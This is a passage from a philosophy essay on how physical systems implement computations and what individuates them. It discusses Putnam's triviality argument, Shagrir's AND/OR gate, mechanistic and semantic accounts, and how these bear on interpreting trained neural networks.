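Each of these devices performs a handful of computations. Some philosophers have made the much stronger claim that almost every physical system implements every computation. If that were true, we would learn nothing about a network from a description of its computation, since the description would be equally true of a stone. John Searle claimed that the wall behind him was running the word processor Wordstar, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules has the same structure as the program. Shagrir explicitly distances his claim from this stronger one, holding only that some physical systems implement more than one computation.

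Hilary Putnam gave the most detailed argument for the stronger claim in 1988. His argument relies on an undemanding form of the matching account of implementation, which *Computation in Context* (2024) calls the simple mapping account. This account requires only that physical states be paired with formal states and follow one another in the order the formal rules require of those formal states.

Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets out Putnam's proof and then criticises it. A finite-state automaton is an abstract machine with a limited number of states and a rule for what follows each. Putnam's example alternates between two states, A and B. Take a rock between 12:00 and 12:07. Radiation and gravity from its surroundings keep changing it slightly, so it is never in exactly the same total physical state twice. Call the range of states it passes through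 in the first minute s₁, in the second minute s₂, and so on up to s₇. Now define two new physical states:

- a = s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇
- b = s₂ or s₄ or s₆

Over the seven minutes the rock goes through a, b, a, b, a, b, a. If we pair a with A and b with B, the rock has implemented the automaton. This works for any automaton that takes no input, because we can always group the rock's states to fit the required sequence. Papayannopoulos and colleagues therefore describe triviality as grouping indeterminacy with no restrictions on the groupings.

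Chalmers objects that the rock only happened to go through this sequence. He argues that a system implements an automaton only if it would go from any given state to the right next state, even if conditions around it were somewhat different. The rock doesn't meet this requirement, because if a cloud had covered the sun at 12:03, the rock might have entered a state that belongs to neither a nor b. The system must also implement the parts of the automaton that a particular run doesn't use. If the automaton has a further rule that leads from C to D, something in the rock has to correspond to C and lead reliably to whatever corresponds to D, but Putnam's construction pairs nothing with C.

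These requirements rule out Putnam's rock, but Chalmers shows that some quite simple systems still meet them. A system implements every automaton that takes no input if it contains a clock, which passes through a fixed series of states whatever happens around it, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. With the dial at one position, the clock's states can correspond to the states an automaton passes through from one starting point, and other positions can cover any states this leaves out.

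Automata with inputs are harder to implement, because the system has to respond differently to different inputs. But a system with a dial and a record of all its inputs implements every automaton that has the same input-output behaviour as the system. Chalmers gives the example of a program that laboriously tests whether a number is prime and then outputs 0 whatever the result. A device that always outputs 0 would implement this program if it had a dial and kept a record of the numbers it received. Chalmers finds this counterintuitive, so he turns to automata whose states have several components. He requires each component to correspond to a separate region of the physical system and to change according to the automaton's rules. Very few physical systems implement a complex automaton of this kind.

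Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, defends a weaker version of Putnam's result. He argues that over a limited period every open system implements an automaton's trace, the series of states the automaton actually goes through as it runs one program on one input. He uses this result against the idea that we can explain conscious experience functionally. Chalmers agrees that Putnam's construction reproduces a trace, but denies that this amounts to implementing the automaton. A trace is not enough to tell computations apart, since a gate that only ever received 0, 0 and 1, 1 would leave the same trace whether it was an AND gate or an OR gate. Interpretability researchers also go beyond the trace when they ablate or patch a component, because they are asking what the network would do under conditions that did not occur.

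Shagrir's three-range gate passes these tests. On either grouping, it gives the right output for every combination of inputs, whether or not that combination ever occurs. His groupings are also less contrived than Putnam's, because they join neighbouring ranges of a single physical quantity, while Putnam joins whatever states the rock happened to be in at alternate minutes. Matthias Scheutz has proposed also requiring that the groupings come from an established physical theory, such as circuit theory. On his account, the gate's most detailed description is a function of three values. Shagrir accepts this, but replies that any system that implements the three-valued function also implements AND and OR. Chalmers himself accepts that some systems perform more than one computation and does not find it alarming.

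A theory can therefore explain why rocks don't run word processors without identifying which computation the gate performs. *Implementation, individuation, and triviality in computational theories* argues that confusion about triviality is one reason philosophers have failed to separate claims about implementation from claims about individuation.

Relabelling also needs limits. Consider a device that only checks whether a number is even. If we take 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on to stand for the primes 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on, and the odd numbers to stand for everything else, the device becomes a test for primes. The difficult part is now making the list that pairs the device's numbers with ours. Papayannopoulos and colleagues mention a similar case, and note that unrestricted interpretation would even let simple machines solve problems that no computer can solve. They do not try to draw a line between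 acceptable and deviant interpretations. Reading the invented network as a multiplier does not raise this problem, because the list has four entries and the network still has to combine the two inputs correctly.

### A locust neurone that adds or multiplies

Fresco and colleagues conclude that there is often no fact of the matter about which function a system computes, and they do not regard this as a defect philosophers must fix. But a scientist who explains an animal's behaviour by saying that a neurone computes AND, when OR fits the neurone equally well, needs a reason for preferring AND. Saying only that it computes one or the other would still predict what the neurone does, but Fresco and colleagues argue that this is less informative and would end the investigation too early.

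Their main example is a neurone in the locust that detects approaching objects. Its firing rate peaks when the object reaches a certain apparent size, and this usually triggers an escape. The neurone receives one signal that depends on the object's apparent size and another on how fast that size is growing. Fabrizio Gabbiani and his colleagues asked whether the neurone adds these signals or multiplies them. Addition couldn't reproduce the firing rates they recorded. The evidence pointed to multiplication in three steps: the neurone's branches compress the signals roughly logarithmically, the compressed signals add where the branches meet, which roughly corresponds to multiplying the originals, and the zone that generates the neurone's output approximately reverses the compression.

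At first the data from these experiments did not show whether the whole neurone added or multiplied, but further data did. The question had been underdetermined for lack of evidence, like the dispute about networks trained on group operations. More recordings would not settle what the place where the branches meet computes. It adds if we take its inputs as plain quantities and multiplies if we take them as logarithms, and both descriptions already fit everything it does. Fresco and colleagues say that the surrounding parts of the neurone "tap off" multiplication, and that different surroundings could tap off addition from the same place. They also acknowledge a difficulty that Shagrir raised. If the surrounding parts compute as well, it may be indeterminate what they compute, and then the scientist can say only that one part multiplies relative to a certain description of the others.

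Fresco and colleagues also suggest that brains exploit indeterminacy by using one structure for several purposes, with different computations used in different surroundings. They present this as speculation and offer no evidence for it.

Papayannopoulos and colleagues focus more on keeping the two kinds of indeterminacy apart than on the brain. A system can have both, either one alone, or neither. Fresco and colleagues, by contrast, fit Shagrir's gate into the same general framework as Sprevak's and leave open whether the two cases differ in kind. The distinction matters because a philosopher may treat the cases differently. Most philosophers accept that a gate we can read as AND or OR is computationally indeterminate. Dewhurst agrees that the voltages leave the gate's logical function open but denies that this function is what the gate computes. For him, relabelling raises no question about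 computation, and Shagrir's gate has one computational structure, with three kinds of state.

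## Individuation by internal physical and functional properties

Philosophers who deny that content individuates computations need another criterion. Piccinini appeals to the system's mechanism, and most other accounts based only on the system's internal properties began as amendments to his.

### Piccinini's mechanistic account

On Piccinini's account, a physical system computes if it is a mechanism with the function of manipulating medium-independent vehicles according to a rule. Maley (2023) quotes Piccinini's 2015 definitions in *Medium Independence and the Failure of the Mechanistic Account of Computation*. A rule is any map from inputs, and possibly internal states, to outputs, and the system need not store or consult it. A vehicle is a physical variable, such as the voltage at a point in a circuit, or a value of that variable.

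"Function" here means what something is for. Fuentes writes in *Computational Systems as Higher-order Mechanisms* that Piccinini's 2020 definition counts a causal role as a function if it regularly contributes to a goal of organisms. The heart pumps blood and also makes a noise, but only the pumping helps the animal survive. This requirement excludes planetary systems. It also lets Piccinini say that a calculator that returns a wrong sum has malfunctioned, when we might otherwise say it has correctly computed a different mathematical function.

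In the 2015 version, a vehicle is medium-independent if the rule responds only to differences along certain dimensions and ignores every other physical property. A logic gate, for example, responds to voltage but not to colour or temperature. The same computation can therefore run in any medium with enough distinguishable states. The 2020 version requires that both the mechanism and the things it manipulates can be made of different materials. Piccinini contrasts a mousetrap with a device that takes X and Y and returns X to the power Y. A mousetrap may use springs or a laser and a falling cage, but it has to catch mice, whereas the second device can work on anything that takes enough different values.

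In digital computing, the vehicles are strings of digits. A digit is a type of physical state, and two voltages belong to the same type if the mechanism processes them in the same way. The labels "0" and "1" are arbitrary, but the mechanism determines how voltages are grouped. Piccinini can therefore reply to the relabelling of Sprevak's gate that the gate performs one operation on two types of digit, and that AND or OR appears only when an observer pairs the digits with truth values.

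In a discussion of *Computation without Representation*, Piccinini supports this reply by distinguishing functions over digits from functions over what the digits denote. Addition over numbers is the same function in Roman and Arabic notation, but addition over numerals is a different function in each, because VI and IV give X, while 6 and 4 give 10. Piccinini individuates computations by the functions over digits, so the invented network that adds modulo 4 or multiplies modulo 5 performs one computation, and its two users disagree only about what its units denote.

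This reply does not cover Shagrir's gate with low, middle and high voltages, because its AND and OR descriptions group the voltages differently. Dewhurst reports that Piccinini concedes that the gate implements several computations and says that context determines which is most explanatory. Fresco, Artiga and Wolf (2024) argue in *Teleofunction in the Service of Computational Individuation* that Piccinini's strategy cannot adequately handle this case. Appealing to context also means relying on more than the device's internal properties.

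### Dewhurst's argument

Dewhurst takes Piccinini's account as his starting point but rejects the concession. His argument about Sprevak's gate has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Nothing about the gate settles whether it computes AND or OR until someone assigns truth values to its voltages.
2. What the gate does with voltages is settled. It gives 5 V for two inputs of 5 V and 0 V for every other pair.
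3. This profile distinguishes the gate from gates with other profiles, including its mirror image, which gives 0 V for two inputs of 0 V and 5 V for every other pair.
4. Individuating a computation requires only that we distinguish it from others by how the mechanism transforms its digits.
5. The voltage profile therefore individuates the gate's computation, and "AND" or "OR" is an interpretation that someone adds afterwards.

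Sprevak would accept the first two premises. The third is less obvious, because the mirror-image gate can also serve as an AND gate if 0 V stands for true. Dewhurst admits that the two gates perhaps do not differ computationally when considered in isolation. But if we put them in one system and give each the inputs 0 V and 5 V, one returns 0 V and the other 5 V. If we call one of them AND, we must then call the other OR. Dewhurst adds that we could read the pair as an adder. This works if we count the 5 V signals, since as many always come out as go in. It does not work in binary notation, because two inputs of 5 V make both gates return 5 V, which would read as 11, or three instead of two.

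Those who think the logical function is part of the computation will reject the fourth premise. Dewhurst replies that their view risks being circular. If computational structure helps determine what a system's states represent, then what the states represent cannot also determine the computational structure. This is a good reply to anyone who hopes to explain content by computation, but it doesn't apply to someone who explains content in another way, such as by causal relations to the environment.

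### When the voltages differ

Dewhurst raises the main objection to his own view. A pair of three-level gates can add 0 and 1, and so can a pair of ordinary gates that respond only to whether a voltage is above or below 5 V. Many people would say both pairs perform the same computation. Dewhurst denies this because one pair has three types of digit and the other has two. He says the pairs share an algorithm but differ in computational structure.

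The same reasoning separates devices that differ much less. In *Computational Individuation*, Doherty discusses an example from the philosopher Dimitri Coelho Mollo. One device treats 0–4 V as low and 5–10 V as high, and another treats 0–5 V as low and 6–10 V as high. Their input-output tables are the same once we replace the voltages with "low" and "high". If physical differences individuate computations, these devices compute different things, and so do two chips from the same production line with slightly different tolerances. A gate that runs on water pressure could not perform the same computation as any of them. Computational identity would then be almost the same as physical identity, and we would learn very little from hearing that two systems perform the same computation.

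Dewhurst suggests that experts could decide which properties matter, so that voltage counts and temperature does not. The alternative is to accept that no two physical systems are computationally equivalent, which he recognises may seem absurd. He notes that other sciences have the same problem, since no two cardiovascular systems are physically identical, and proposes that only the properties a system's processing parts can detect are relevant. This excludes temperature, but it does not put Coelho Mollo's devices in the same class, because 5 V counts as high in one and low in the other. Experts would no doubt ignore that difference, but then their reason for ignoring it, rather than the physical profile, would determine which devices are computationally equivalent.

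### Comparing roles instead of voltages

Fresco and Miłkowski (2019), in *Mechanistic Computational Individuation without Biting the Bullet*, ask whether a system's dynamics determine the mathematical function it computes. As Doherty describes it, they amend Dewhurst's view so that systems made of different materials can again share a computation, but they accept that structure leaves the choice between AND and OR open. Doherty regards this as accepting a different unwelcome consequence. Such an amendment would let the three-level device share its computation with a copy that has different voltage thresholds, or with one that runs on water pressure, but would leave open whether they compute AND.

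Coelho Mollo proposes a similar but more detailed fix. He puts physical states in the same equivalence class if the processing device responds to them in the same way, and treats these classes as the digits. His two devices then have the same table and perform the same computation. The system's function of performing computations determines which of its features are relevant. Coelho Mollo reserves the term "mechanism" for the implementation, which explains how transistors or valves produce the transitions. According to Fuentes, he does so because a computational description only restricts a system's degrees of freedom, which Coelho Mollo considers too little for a mechanistic explanation.

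On this view, the three-level device has three digits. Low and middle belong to different classes because they give different outputs when the other input is low. Middle and high likewise give different outputs when the other input is high. The device therefore computes a single three-valued function, which is neither AND nor OR, and similar devices that use other voltages compute the same function. But if an engineer uses the device as an AND gate and later replaces it with an ordinary two-level AND gate, the computation changes, even if nothing else in the machine is affected. We could avoid this result by counting only the differences that matter to the rest of the machine, but which differences matter depends on facts outside the device.

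Fuentes keeps computations within the mechanistic framework by introducing a more abstract kind of mechanism. Two ordinary mechanisms are of the same type if they have the same concrete components, performing the same activities in the same arrangement. A higher-order mechanism consists of "generalized basic components", such as logic gates, that many physical systems have in common. For example, a half-adder adds two binary digits by using an XOR gate for the sum and an AND gate for the carry. A half-adder made of transistors and one made of vacuum tubes are different ordinary mechanisms but the same higher-order mechanism. Two devices can share a table of sums and carries without sharing a higher-order mechanism, because the table only describes what a mechanism would explain. Fuentes's standard is therefore stricter than sameness of function but looser than sameness of parts, and a standard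 for neural networks would also have to be.

He also explains why experiments alone cannot supply this standard. Researchers establish that a part belongs to a mechanism by interfering with the part while observing the whole, and by activating the whole while observing the part. Such experiments always act on one physical version, so in a half-adder they will show that the properties of its transistors or vacuum tubes matter. Deciding which of these details to omit requires a further rule, and Fuentes's rule is to describe a whole class of systems with a small common set of components. Ablation and patching have the same limitation because they also act on one network at a time.

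The three-level device is difficult for Fuentes because he allows the components to depend on the chosen formalism. Digital systems, for example, can consist of logic gates or of the cells of a cellular automaton, a grid whose squares change according to their neighbours. Three-valued gates give a single description of the device, but with two-valued gates we can still describe it as AND or as OR. The preference for a small set of components seems to favour two-valued gates, which brings the indeterminacy back. Even the half-adder has a second description, which we get by swapping its labels.

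### Whether structure can distinguish 0 from 1

Doherty argues that anyone who individuates computations by structure alone, and accepts the indeterminacy between AND and OR, is led to the absurd result that binary computation has only one digit. If structure determined which digit was which, it would also determine whether a gate was AND or OR, and it does not. Doherty then tries to prove that the two digits are structurally identical, using the function that exchanges them, f(x) = NOT x. Since AND and OR are duals, this exchange only makes them trade places. Doherty concludes that it preserves the structure of the whole system, which would make it an automorphism. Critics of structuralism in mathematics use similar exchanges, such as swapping the complex numbers a + bi and a − bi. If 0 and 1 have the same structure, and structure is all that individuates them, then they are the same digit.

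According to Doherty, Dewhurst avoids this result by using different voltages to distinguish digits, but gives up medium independence by doing so. Coelho Mollo does not avoid it, because one can swap his equivalence classes too. Doherty applies the same argument to Fresco and Miłkowski.

The proof is weaker than it appears. Because the exchange turns AND into OR, it preserves a system's structure only if each gate has a counterpart it can swap places with. Sprevak's gate on its own has no counterpart. It returns 5 V for one pair of inputs and 0 V for the other three, so its structure distinguishes the two digits, although it does not determine which to call 1.

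The three-level device suits Doherty's argument better. If we exchange low and high throughout its table and leave middle alone, the table stays the same. But low and high cannot be a single digit. Two high inputs give a high output, while a high and a low input give a middle output. If low and high were one digit, these would be the same pair of inputs and would have to give the same output. Two positions in a structure can be interchangeable and still be distinct, so Coelho Mollo does not have to go back to individuating digits by voltage.

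### Locks, sprinklers and neurones

Maley thinks the problem is medium independence itself. He argues that we can't infer it from how a system behaves or take it from the definition of the rule.

If we infer computation from behaviour, too many things compute. A cylinder lock takes the pattern of heights along a key as input and has two outputs, locked and unlocked. The key's colour, material and temperature don't affect it, and people make locks to respond to keys in this way. So the lock computes on Piccinini's 2015 definition, as do a lawn sprinkler, which responds to water pressure, and a Watt governor, which regulates a steam engine by responding to its speed. Piccinini doesn't want to count such devices as computers.

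If medium independence comes from a definition, the account fits artificial computers, because engineers build them to carry out abstract rules, but it rules out brains, which have no such definition. Sonya Bahar and Piccinini had argued that neural spikes are medium-independent partly because silicon circuits could produce them too. Maley replies that this shows only that we can make the same thing from different materials, as we can with corkscrews, which Piccinini classes as medium-dependent.

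Fuentes answers with the 2020 definition, which requires the vehicles to be multiply realisable. A cylinder lock as such fails this requirement because it has to respond to shape. Yet Fuentes accepts that the lock computes if we describe its function as opening only for the right pattern, because a magnetic card reader could do the same job. He still excludes the sprinkler because its purpose does not depend on exactly how fast it turns. This reason does not exclude the Watt governor, whose purpose does depend on speed. Fuentes could perhaps say that the governor is tied to steam engines as a mousetrap is tied to mice, but someone could equally say that a lock is tied to doors. On his reply, whether a device computes depends on how we describe its purpose, which its parts alone do not determine.

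Trained neural networks fit both halves of Maley's dilemma. Engineers define a network's arithmetic when they write the formulas for its units, before any chip runs them. Researchers have to infer the algorithm that training produces from the network's behaviour, as they do with neurones, because no one has defined it in advance.

### Intrinsic computational functionalism

In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, Ma and Kanai (2026) defend the claim that some computational organisation does not depend on an observer. They argue that if consciousness depends on a computational property, a conscious system must have that property however anyone labels its states.

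They set two conditions. First, the property must stay the same under any renaming of the system's variables that leaves the dynamics unchanged. Second, it must consist in an organisation of variables that constrain one another, which shows in how the system responds to interventions. A lookup table that reproduces a network's outputs fails the second condition, because changing its internal states does not have the effects that changing the network's units would have. The property "computes AND rather than OR" fails the first condition for Sprevak's gate, because it changes when we swap the labels.

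To explain how much depends on the observer, Ma and Kanai distinguish three choices a researcher has to make: the labels, the partition (the system's boundary, its variables and the permitted interventions) and the grain (how finely to distinguish states). Labels are arbitrary and cannot be empirically wrong, but a partition can be, because interventions may fail to produce the effects it predicts. Ma and Kanai hold that once the partition is fixed, the system's dynamics can determine the grain. One criterion they mention is effective information, which measures how well a system's transitions distinguish its possible next states when someone intervenes on the present one.

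We can calculate this for the three-level device. If we set the inputs at random and the device always responds in the same way, effective information is the entropy of the output:

EI = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the probability of each output. Nine equally likely pairs of inputs give one low output, one high output and seven middle ones, so EI is about 0.99 bits. If we group the voltages into two states, four equally likely pairs give one label three times and the other once, so EI is about 0.81 bits. This is true of both the AND grouping and the OR grouping. Of the three descriptions, the criterion therefore selects the one with three states, as Dewhurst and Coelho Mollo do, while AND and OR tie.

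Ma and Kanai do not claim that anything inside a system determines the partition, so the grain is independent of the observer only once someone has chosen the partition well. Different criteria may yield different grains, and choosing between criteria requires a theory of what the property is supposed to explain. They also leave open whether relations to the environment or facts about purpose help individuate computations.

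### What a circuit diagram provides

A diagram of the circuit for y in the small network has to include the units' formulas to satisfy any of these views. The dots and arrows alone would be the same whether the units add or multiply.

With the formulas, the diagram meets Dewhurst's condition if activations count as the physical states. It also meets Ma and Kanai's condition about renaming, since the formulas work the same way whatever we call the variables. Ma and Kanai also require that variables constrain one another, which is harder to meet because influence in this network runs only from input to output.

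The diagram meets most of Coelho Mollo's requirements, because the formulas show which differences in activation affect later units. Fuentes requires the circuit to use components that other networks share, and he accepts neurones with weighted connections as such components. But Coelho Mollo, Fuentes and Piccinini also require the system to have the function of computing, which depends on its design, training or use, and the diagram shows none of these. For inputs of 1 and 2, even adding that function would not settle which of the two researchers is right. None of these views counts checking a pair or measuring a distance as part of what the circuit computes, because both are interpretations of the same transitions.

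## Individuation by representational content

Semantic accounts individuate a computation partly by what the system's states represent. Their defenders start from devices that fit two computations equally well, such as the gate with low, middle and high voltages, and argue that content determines which of the two the device performs.

### Shagrir's master argument

In his 2022 book, Shagrir calls his main argument for this view the master argument. It has four premises and a conclusion:

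1. A physical system can implement several automata at the same time.
2. When we classify such a system by what it computes, we may count one automaton in one context and a different one in another.
3. Something must therefore determine which automaton counts in a given context.
4. The content of the system's states determines this, at least in part.
5. Content therefore helps individuate the system's computation.

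The three-range gate implements both AND and OR. Shagrir pairs it with a second gate that receives the same two inputs. The second gate's output is high if exactly one input is high, low if both are low, and middle otherwise. If only high voltages count as 1, the pair computes AND and XOR, which together add two binary digits. If middle voltages also count as 1, both gates compute OR. For example, two high inputs produce a high output from the first gate and a middle output from the second, which is 10 (binary for two) under the first grouping and 11 under the second.

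One could object that the machine implements a single three-valued structure, and that the adder and the pair of ORs are simplified descriptions of it. In 2001 Shagrir answered with a variant in which the gates' voltages have only two levels and implement the adder, while their temperatures happen to implement the pair of ORs. There may then be no deeper structure from which both follow. But the variant makes it easier to say that two mechanisms share one location and each performs its own computation.

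Shagrir also suggests that complex systems are more likely to have several structures, because they have more units whose values we can group. But more units also add restrictions, since a grouping has to give every unit a consistent rule. His examples show that a system can have two structures, but not how common this is in brains or trained networks.

### Does the task select one structure?

To support the second premise, Shagrir compares this machine with an ordinary adder that has no second reading. Suppose two laboratories each use one of the machines to add. He thinks we would call the machines computationally equivalent, whatever else one of them implements. If the laboratory with the first machine then gives it a task that depends on the OR reading, the machines are no longer computationally equivalent, although neither has changed internally.

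His 2001 paper applies the same reasoning to people. Suppose one neurone in Mary's visual system has three stable levels, while the corresponding neurone in Paul's has two. Mary's visual system then implements structures that Paul's doesn't. A theory of vision that classified people by every structure their visual systems implement would put Mary and Paul in different computational classes, and there might be no two people it could generalise over.

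Coelho Mollo accepts that two-level and three-level devices never perform the same computation, because the three-level device can carry out more functions. Shagrir replies that scientists explain how a visual system finds edges by the mathematical operation it performs on light intensities, and that they would give the same explanation if its cells turned out to have further levels. If only the finest structure were computational, these standard explanations would not be computational.

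This reply is less effective against someone who says that the machine always performs both computations. On that view, the two laboratories' machines are alike in one respect, as wood and metal may be alike in temperature, and only one of the first machine's computations is relevant to adding. Shagrir treats this as agreement with him, because the classification takes only one automaton into account. But someone can agree about which computation explains the adding and still deny that a new task changes what the machine computes.

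The comparison with temperature also raises an objection to the third premise. The wood and the metal can share a temperature without anything selecting it, so an automaton may not need to be selected either. Shagrir answers that listing the automata a system implements requires no selection, but classifying the system computationally does, because the classification may count one machine as an adder and another as a pair of ORs even though both implement an adder. Each machine's intrinsic properties support both automata, so they cannot explain the difference. This answer assumes that the task affects the classification, which someone who thinks each machine performs both computations denies.

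Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir, in *Computational indeterminacy and explanations in cognitive science*, compare the problem of selecting one computational description of a system with cases in which the same evidence fits several theories. They argue that scientists' ordinary methods for choosing between theories can help with both. Such methods give a scientist grounds for believing one description, but they do not establish what makes it correct. Shagrir also denies that observers choose the task a system performs. They can choose whether to study how the visual system works out depth, but it works out depth whether or not anyone studies it.

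### Why content should make the selection

Suppose the three-range gate is part of a device that sorts fruit. If low and middle voltages stand for apples and high voltages for oranges, Shagrir groups low with middle, and the gate computes AND. If we move the gate to a setting where middle voltages stand for oranges too, he groups middle with high, and the gate computes OR.

If the voltages stood for green and red things instead of fruit, with the same boundary between them, the computation would be the same. Shagrir thinks only certain abstract relations among contents make a difference to the computation, such as whether two voltages stand for things of the same class. He calls these relations formal content.

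Shagrir uses this idea to revise a thought experiment by Martin Davies. A component called visex computes depth from the differences between the two eyes' images. A physically identical component, audex, computes properties of sounds in another creature. Davies holds that their computations differ because their contents do, while Egan replies that they have the same formal structure and so compute the same thing. Shagrir agrees with Egan if both tasks group the voltages in the same way. But visex's receptors might fire at 0–5 mV for one kind of light and 5–10 mV for another, while audex's fire at 0–2.5 mV for one kind of sound and 2.5–10 mV for another. The same cells could then act as AND gates in visex and as OR gates in audex.

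These cases show that content can select a grouping, but something else might do so too. Piccinini proposes that the gate's causal relations with its surroundings can select one without any appeal to content. Shagrir responds with a device for which the two criteria select different groupings. Its middle and high outputs stand for oranges and its low outputs for apples, but only high outputs move an arm. The OR grouping explains how the device tells apples from oranges, while the AND grouping explains when the arm moves. Shagrir concludes that anyone who accepts the first explanation as computational has given content a role in individuation. But the AND grouping explains the movement just as well as the OR grouping explains the sorting, so the example does not show that sorting should take priority when we say what the gate computes.

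Shagrir also has to account for systems that represent nothing. Rescorla's example is a drinks machine that takes 5-cent and 10-cent coins and uses three internal states to determine when to release a can. It can follow its rules even if none of its states represents an amount of money. Shagrir accepts that the machine implements an automaton but denies that it computes. If it did compute, content could not individuate its computation. People who think that the machine computes will see Shagrir's denial as a reason to reject the semantic view.

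### Sprevak's argument from the two-voltage gate

Sprevak's gate has only two voltages, so his example doesn't require regrouping them. He argues that any fact about whether the gate computes AND or OR must depend on what the voltages represent.

In this argument, content determines which of two voltages stands for true, whereas in the fruit-sorter it determines which voltages belong together. Formal content therefore has to include more than sameness and difference, because the two voltages have different contents under both readings. Shagrir does include more, noting that an AND gate mirrors the intersection of two classes (the things that belong to both), while an OR gate mirrors their union (the things that belong to at least one).

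Dewhurst's exclusion of truth values from computation answers Sprevak's argument but not the master argument, which concerns the grouping of voltages.

### Egan's mathematical content and cognitive gloss

Egan argues in *How to Think about Mental Content* that mathematical content is part of a computational theory, while other content, which she calls cognitive content, is only a gloss.

One of her examples is a theory of reaching by Shadmehr and Wise. To grasp an object, the brain has to work out how far the hand must travel and in which direction:

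X_dv = X_t − X_ee

Here X_t is the target's position, X_ee is the hand's, and X_dv is the displacement from the hand to the target. If the hand is at (10, 5) and the target at (25, 25), the displacement is (15, 20). The brain then converts this displacement into changes in joint angles. According to the theory, the subtracting mechanism has states that stand for vectors and their difference. A sailor who knows where his ship and a buried treasure are relative to his home port could find his course by the same subtraction.

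Marr's theory of early vision has the same form. A filter in the visual system calculates

∇²G * I(x, y)

where I(x, y) is the light intensity at each point of the image. Combining I with G, a bell-shaped function, blurs the image slightly, and ∇² then measures how the rate of change in intensity itself changes. The filter would calculate this function in an ear as well as in an eye, and even in a world where light behaved differently.

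Egan places cognitive content, such as an edge or the position of a hand, in the gloss. But she includes general facts about the environment in the theory itself, for example that sharp changes in intensity usually occur at the boundaries of objects. These facts and the mathematics together explain why the filter helps an animal see, so she thinks the explanation is complete without the claim that anything represents an edge.

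She also argues that no natural relation gives a state a single cognitive content. A frog snaps at small dark moving things, which are usually flies and usually food. Its visual state has a suitable causal relation to all three, and scientists choose the description that fits the ability they are explaining.

In a fictional example, a visual mechanism tracks edges on Earth, while its physical duplicate on Twin Earth tracks shadows because light behaves differently there. To write one textbook for both planets, an author says that the mechanism represents "edgedows", a category that covers edges and shadows. This label is true on both planets, but readers find it harder to use. The mechanism computes the same function with the same algorithm whether it is said to represent edges, shadows or edgedows.

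Egan can still allow for mistakes. When the mechanism on Earth responds to a shadow as if it were an edge, it computes the same function as always, but in conditions where that function doesn't help the animal see what is there. We call this misrepresentation because we judge the mechanism by the visual task.

In *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience* (2025), Heemskerk argues against Egan that content is a genuine part of the explanation in some areas of neuroscience, and he takes his criteria for explanatory relevance from her work. Her theory also includes much of what a realist about content needs. If a state reliably occurs when an edge is present, and this correlation helps the animal see, the state meets many philosophers' conditions for representing an edge. Egan can accept these facts and still deny that they determine a unique content, so her case depends heavily on examples like the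 frog.

### The sensors and the arm

Shagrir tested this view in a comment on Egan's book *Deflating Mental Representation*. He describes a gate whose output is low if both inputs are low and high otherwise. Its inputs come from two pressure sensors on an arm's grasping surface, and its output controls the arm. High voltages stand for pressure in one set-up, and low voltages do in the other.

| Sensors touched | First set-up: inputs → output | Arm | Second set-up: inputs → output | Arm |
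|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | low, low → low | still | high, high → high | still |
| one | one high, one low → high | moves | one high, one low → high | still |
| both | high, high → high | moves | low, low → low | moves |

OR explains the movement in the first set-up and AND explains it in the second, although the gate is the same. Shagrir argues that the difference comes from what the voltages represent. He also poses a dilemma for Egan. If a computational theory doesn't distinguish the OR and AND explanations, truth values are not part of the theory, and mathematical content is as much a gloss as cognitive content. If the theory does distinguish them, something outside the gate must determine which is correct.

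In *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir*, Egan answers that the external facts are causal, not semantic. She says they may support a gloss in terms of pressure, but the gloss neither explains the movement nor determines the computation. How the gate responds to a given voltage is an internal fact about its causal organisation. She sees nothing indeterminate in the gate's computational description once we have specified what it does at each voltage.

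Egan is right that describing the wiring captures every difference between the two set-ups. But the gate responds to voltages in the same way in both, so its voltage behaviour does not make it an OR gate in one and an AND gate in the other. If she adds the wiring to the description, facts outside the gate determine which function it computes. That is hard to reconcile with her earlier claim that a mechanism's mathematical description does not depend on its surroundings, including the rest of the organism. Her reply therefore answers Shagrir's case for content better than his dilemma.

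Shagrir's solution is also incomplete. In the first set-up, high voltages stand for pressure and low voltages for its absence. The output is high if there is pressure on the left or on the right. Equivalently, it is low if there is no pressure on the left and none on the right. The first description uses "or" and the second uses "and", but the contents are the same. To call the gate an OR gate, we also have to count the presence of pressure as true, and the contents alone do not require this.

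### Whether content can be a cause

A pocket calculator would go through the same steps if its 0s and 1s stood for something else. Many philosophers conclude that computation is insensitive to content, and some infer that content causes nothing. If so, when an animal represents food as being on the left, the content of that representation has no effect on which way the animal turns.

Harbecke and Shagrir (2026), in *From Computational Indeterminacy to the Causal Relevance of Mental Content*, accept that computational processes are insensitive to content, but argue that content can still be causally relevant because one physical state can realise several formal structures. Shagrir made a related point about individuation in his book. Giving new contents to the same computational states does not disturb the process, but different contents can also lead to a different grouping of voltages, and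 so to different computational states. If those states help cause behaviour, content may be relevant to the behaviour by helping determine which states they are.

An opponent can reply that the voltages would move the arm in the same way under any grouping. The argument therefore works only if computational states are causes in their own right, alongside the voltages that realise them. Harbecke and Shagrir say they are neutral on how higher-level causation relates to physical causation. Rescorla, in *The Causal Relevance of Content to Computation* (2012), instead defends content's causal relevance by rejecting the common view that digital computation manipulates symbols according to their form alone.

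### The threat of a circle

Piccinini shares Dewhurst's worry that the semantic view becomes circular if computation helps determine content. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins* (2025) gives computation this role. It describes a vehicle as gaining content from its causes and effects, so the content depends on which algorithm the vehicle helps implement.

Shagrir avoids a strict circle by treating implementation as non-semantic. On his view, the three-range gate implements AND and OR regardless of what its voltages represent, so the voltages' contents could depend on the automata the gate implements. But a middle voltage has the role of 0 in one of these two automata and of 1 in the other, so a content based on that role would be as indeterminate as the computation. For this reason, in 2001 he ruled out contents that consist only of a state's computational role inside the system. His general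 answer to Piccinini is that a theory of mind may explain mental states by computation if it also explains the contents of computational states in other terms.

Causal correlation is one way to assign contents without circularity, and Shagrir assumes it in his examples about the mind. We can record which objects produce which voltages before we decide how to group the voltages. But these correlations select a grouping only after something else has determined which kinds of object matter. Suppose green apples produce low voltages, red apples produce middle ones and oranges produce high ones. Low and middle belong together if the contents are "apple" and "orange", but middle and high belong together if the contents are "green" and "not green".

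The people who design and use a calculator can decide what its states represent. In a trained network, people assign contents to the inputs and outputs by choosing the training data, but usually nobody assigns contents to the units in between.

### Labels for features

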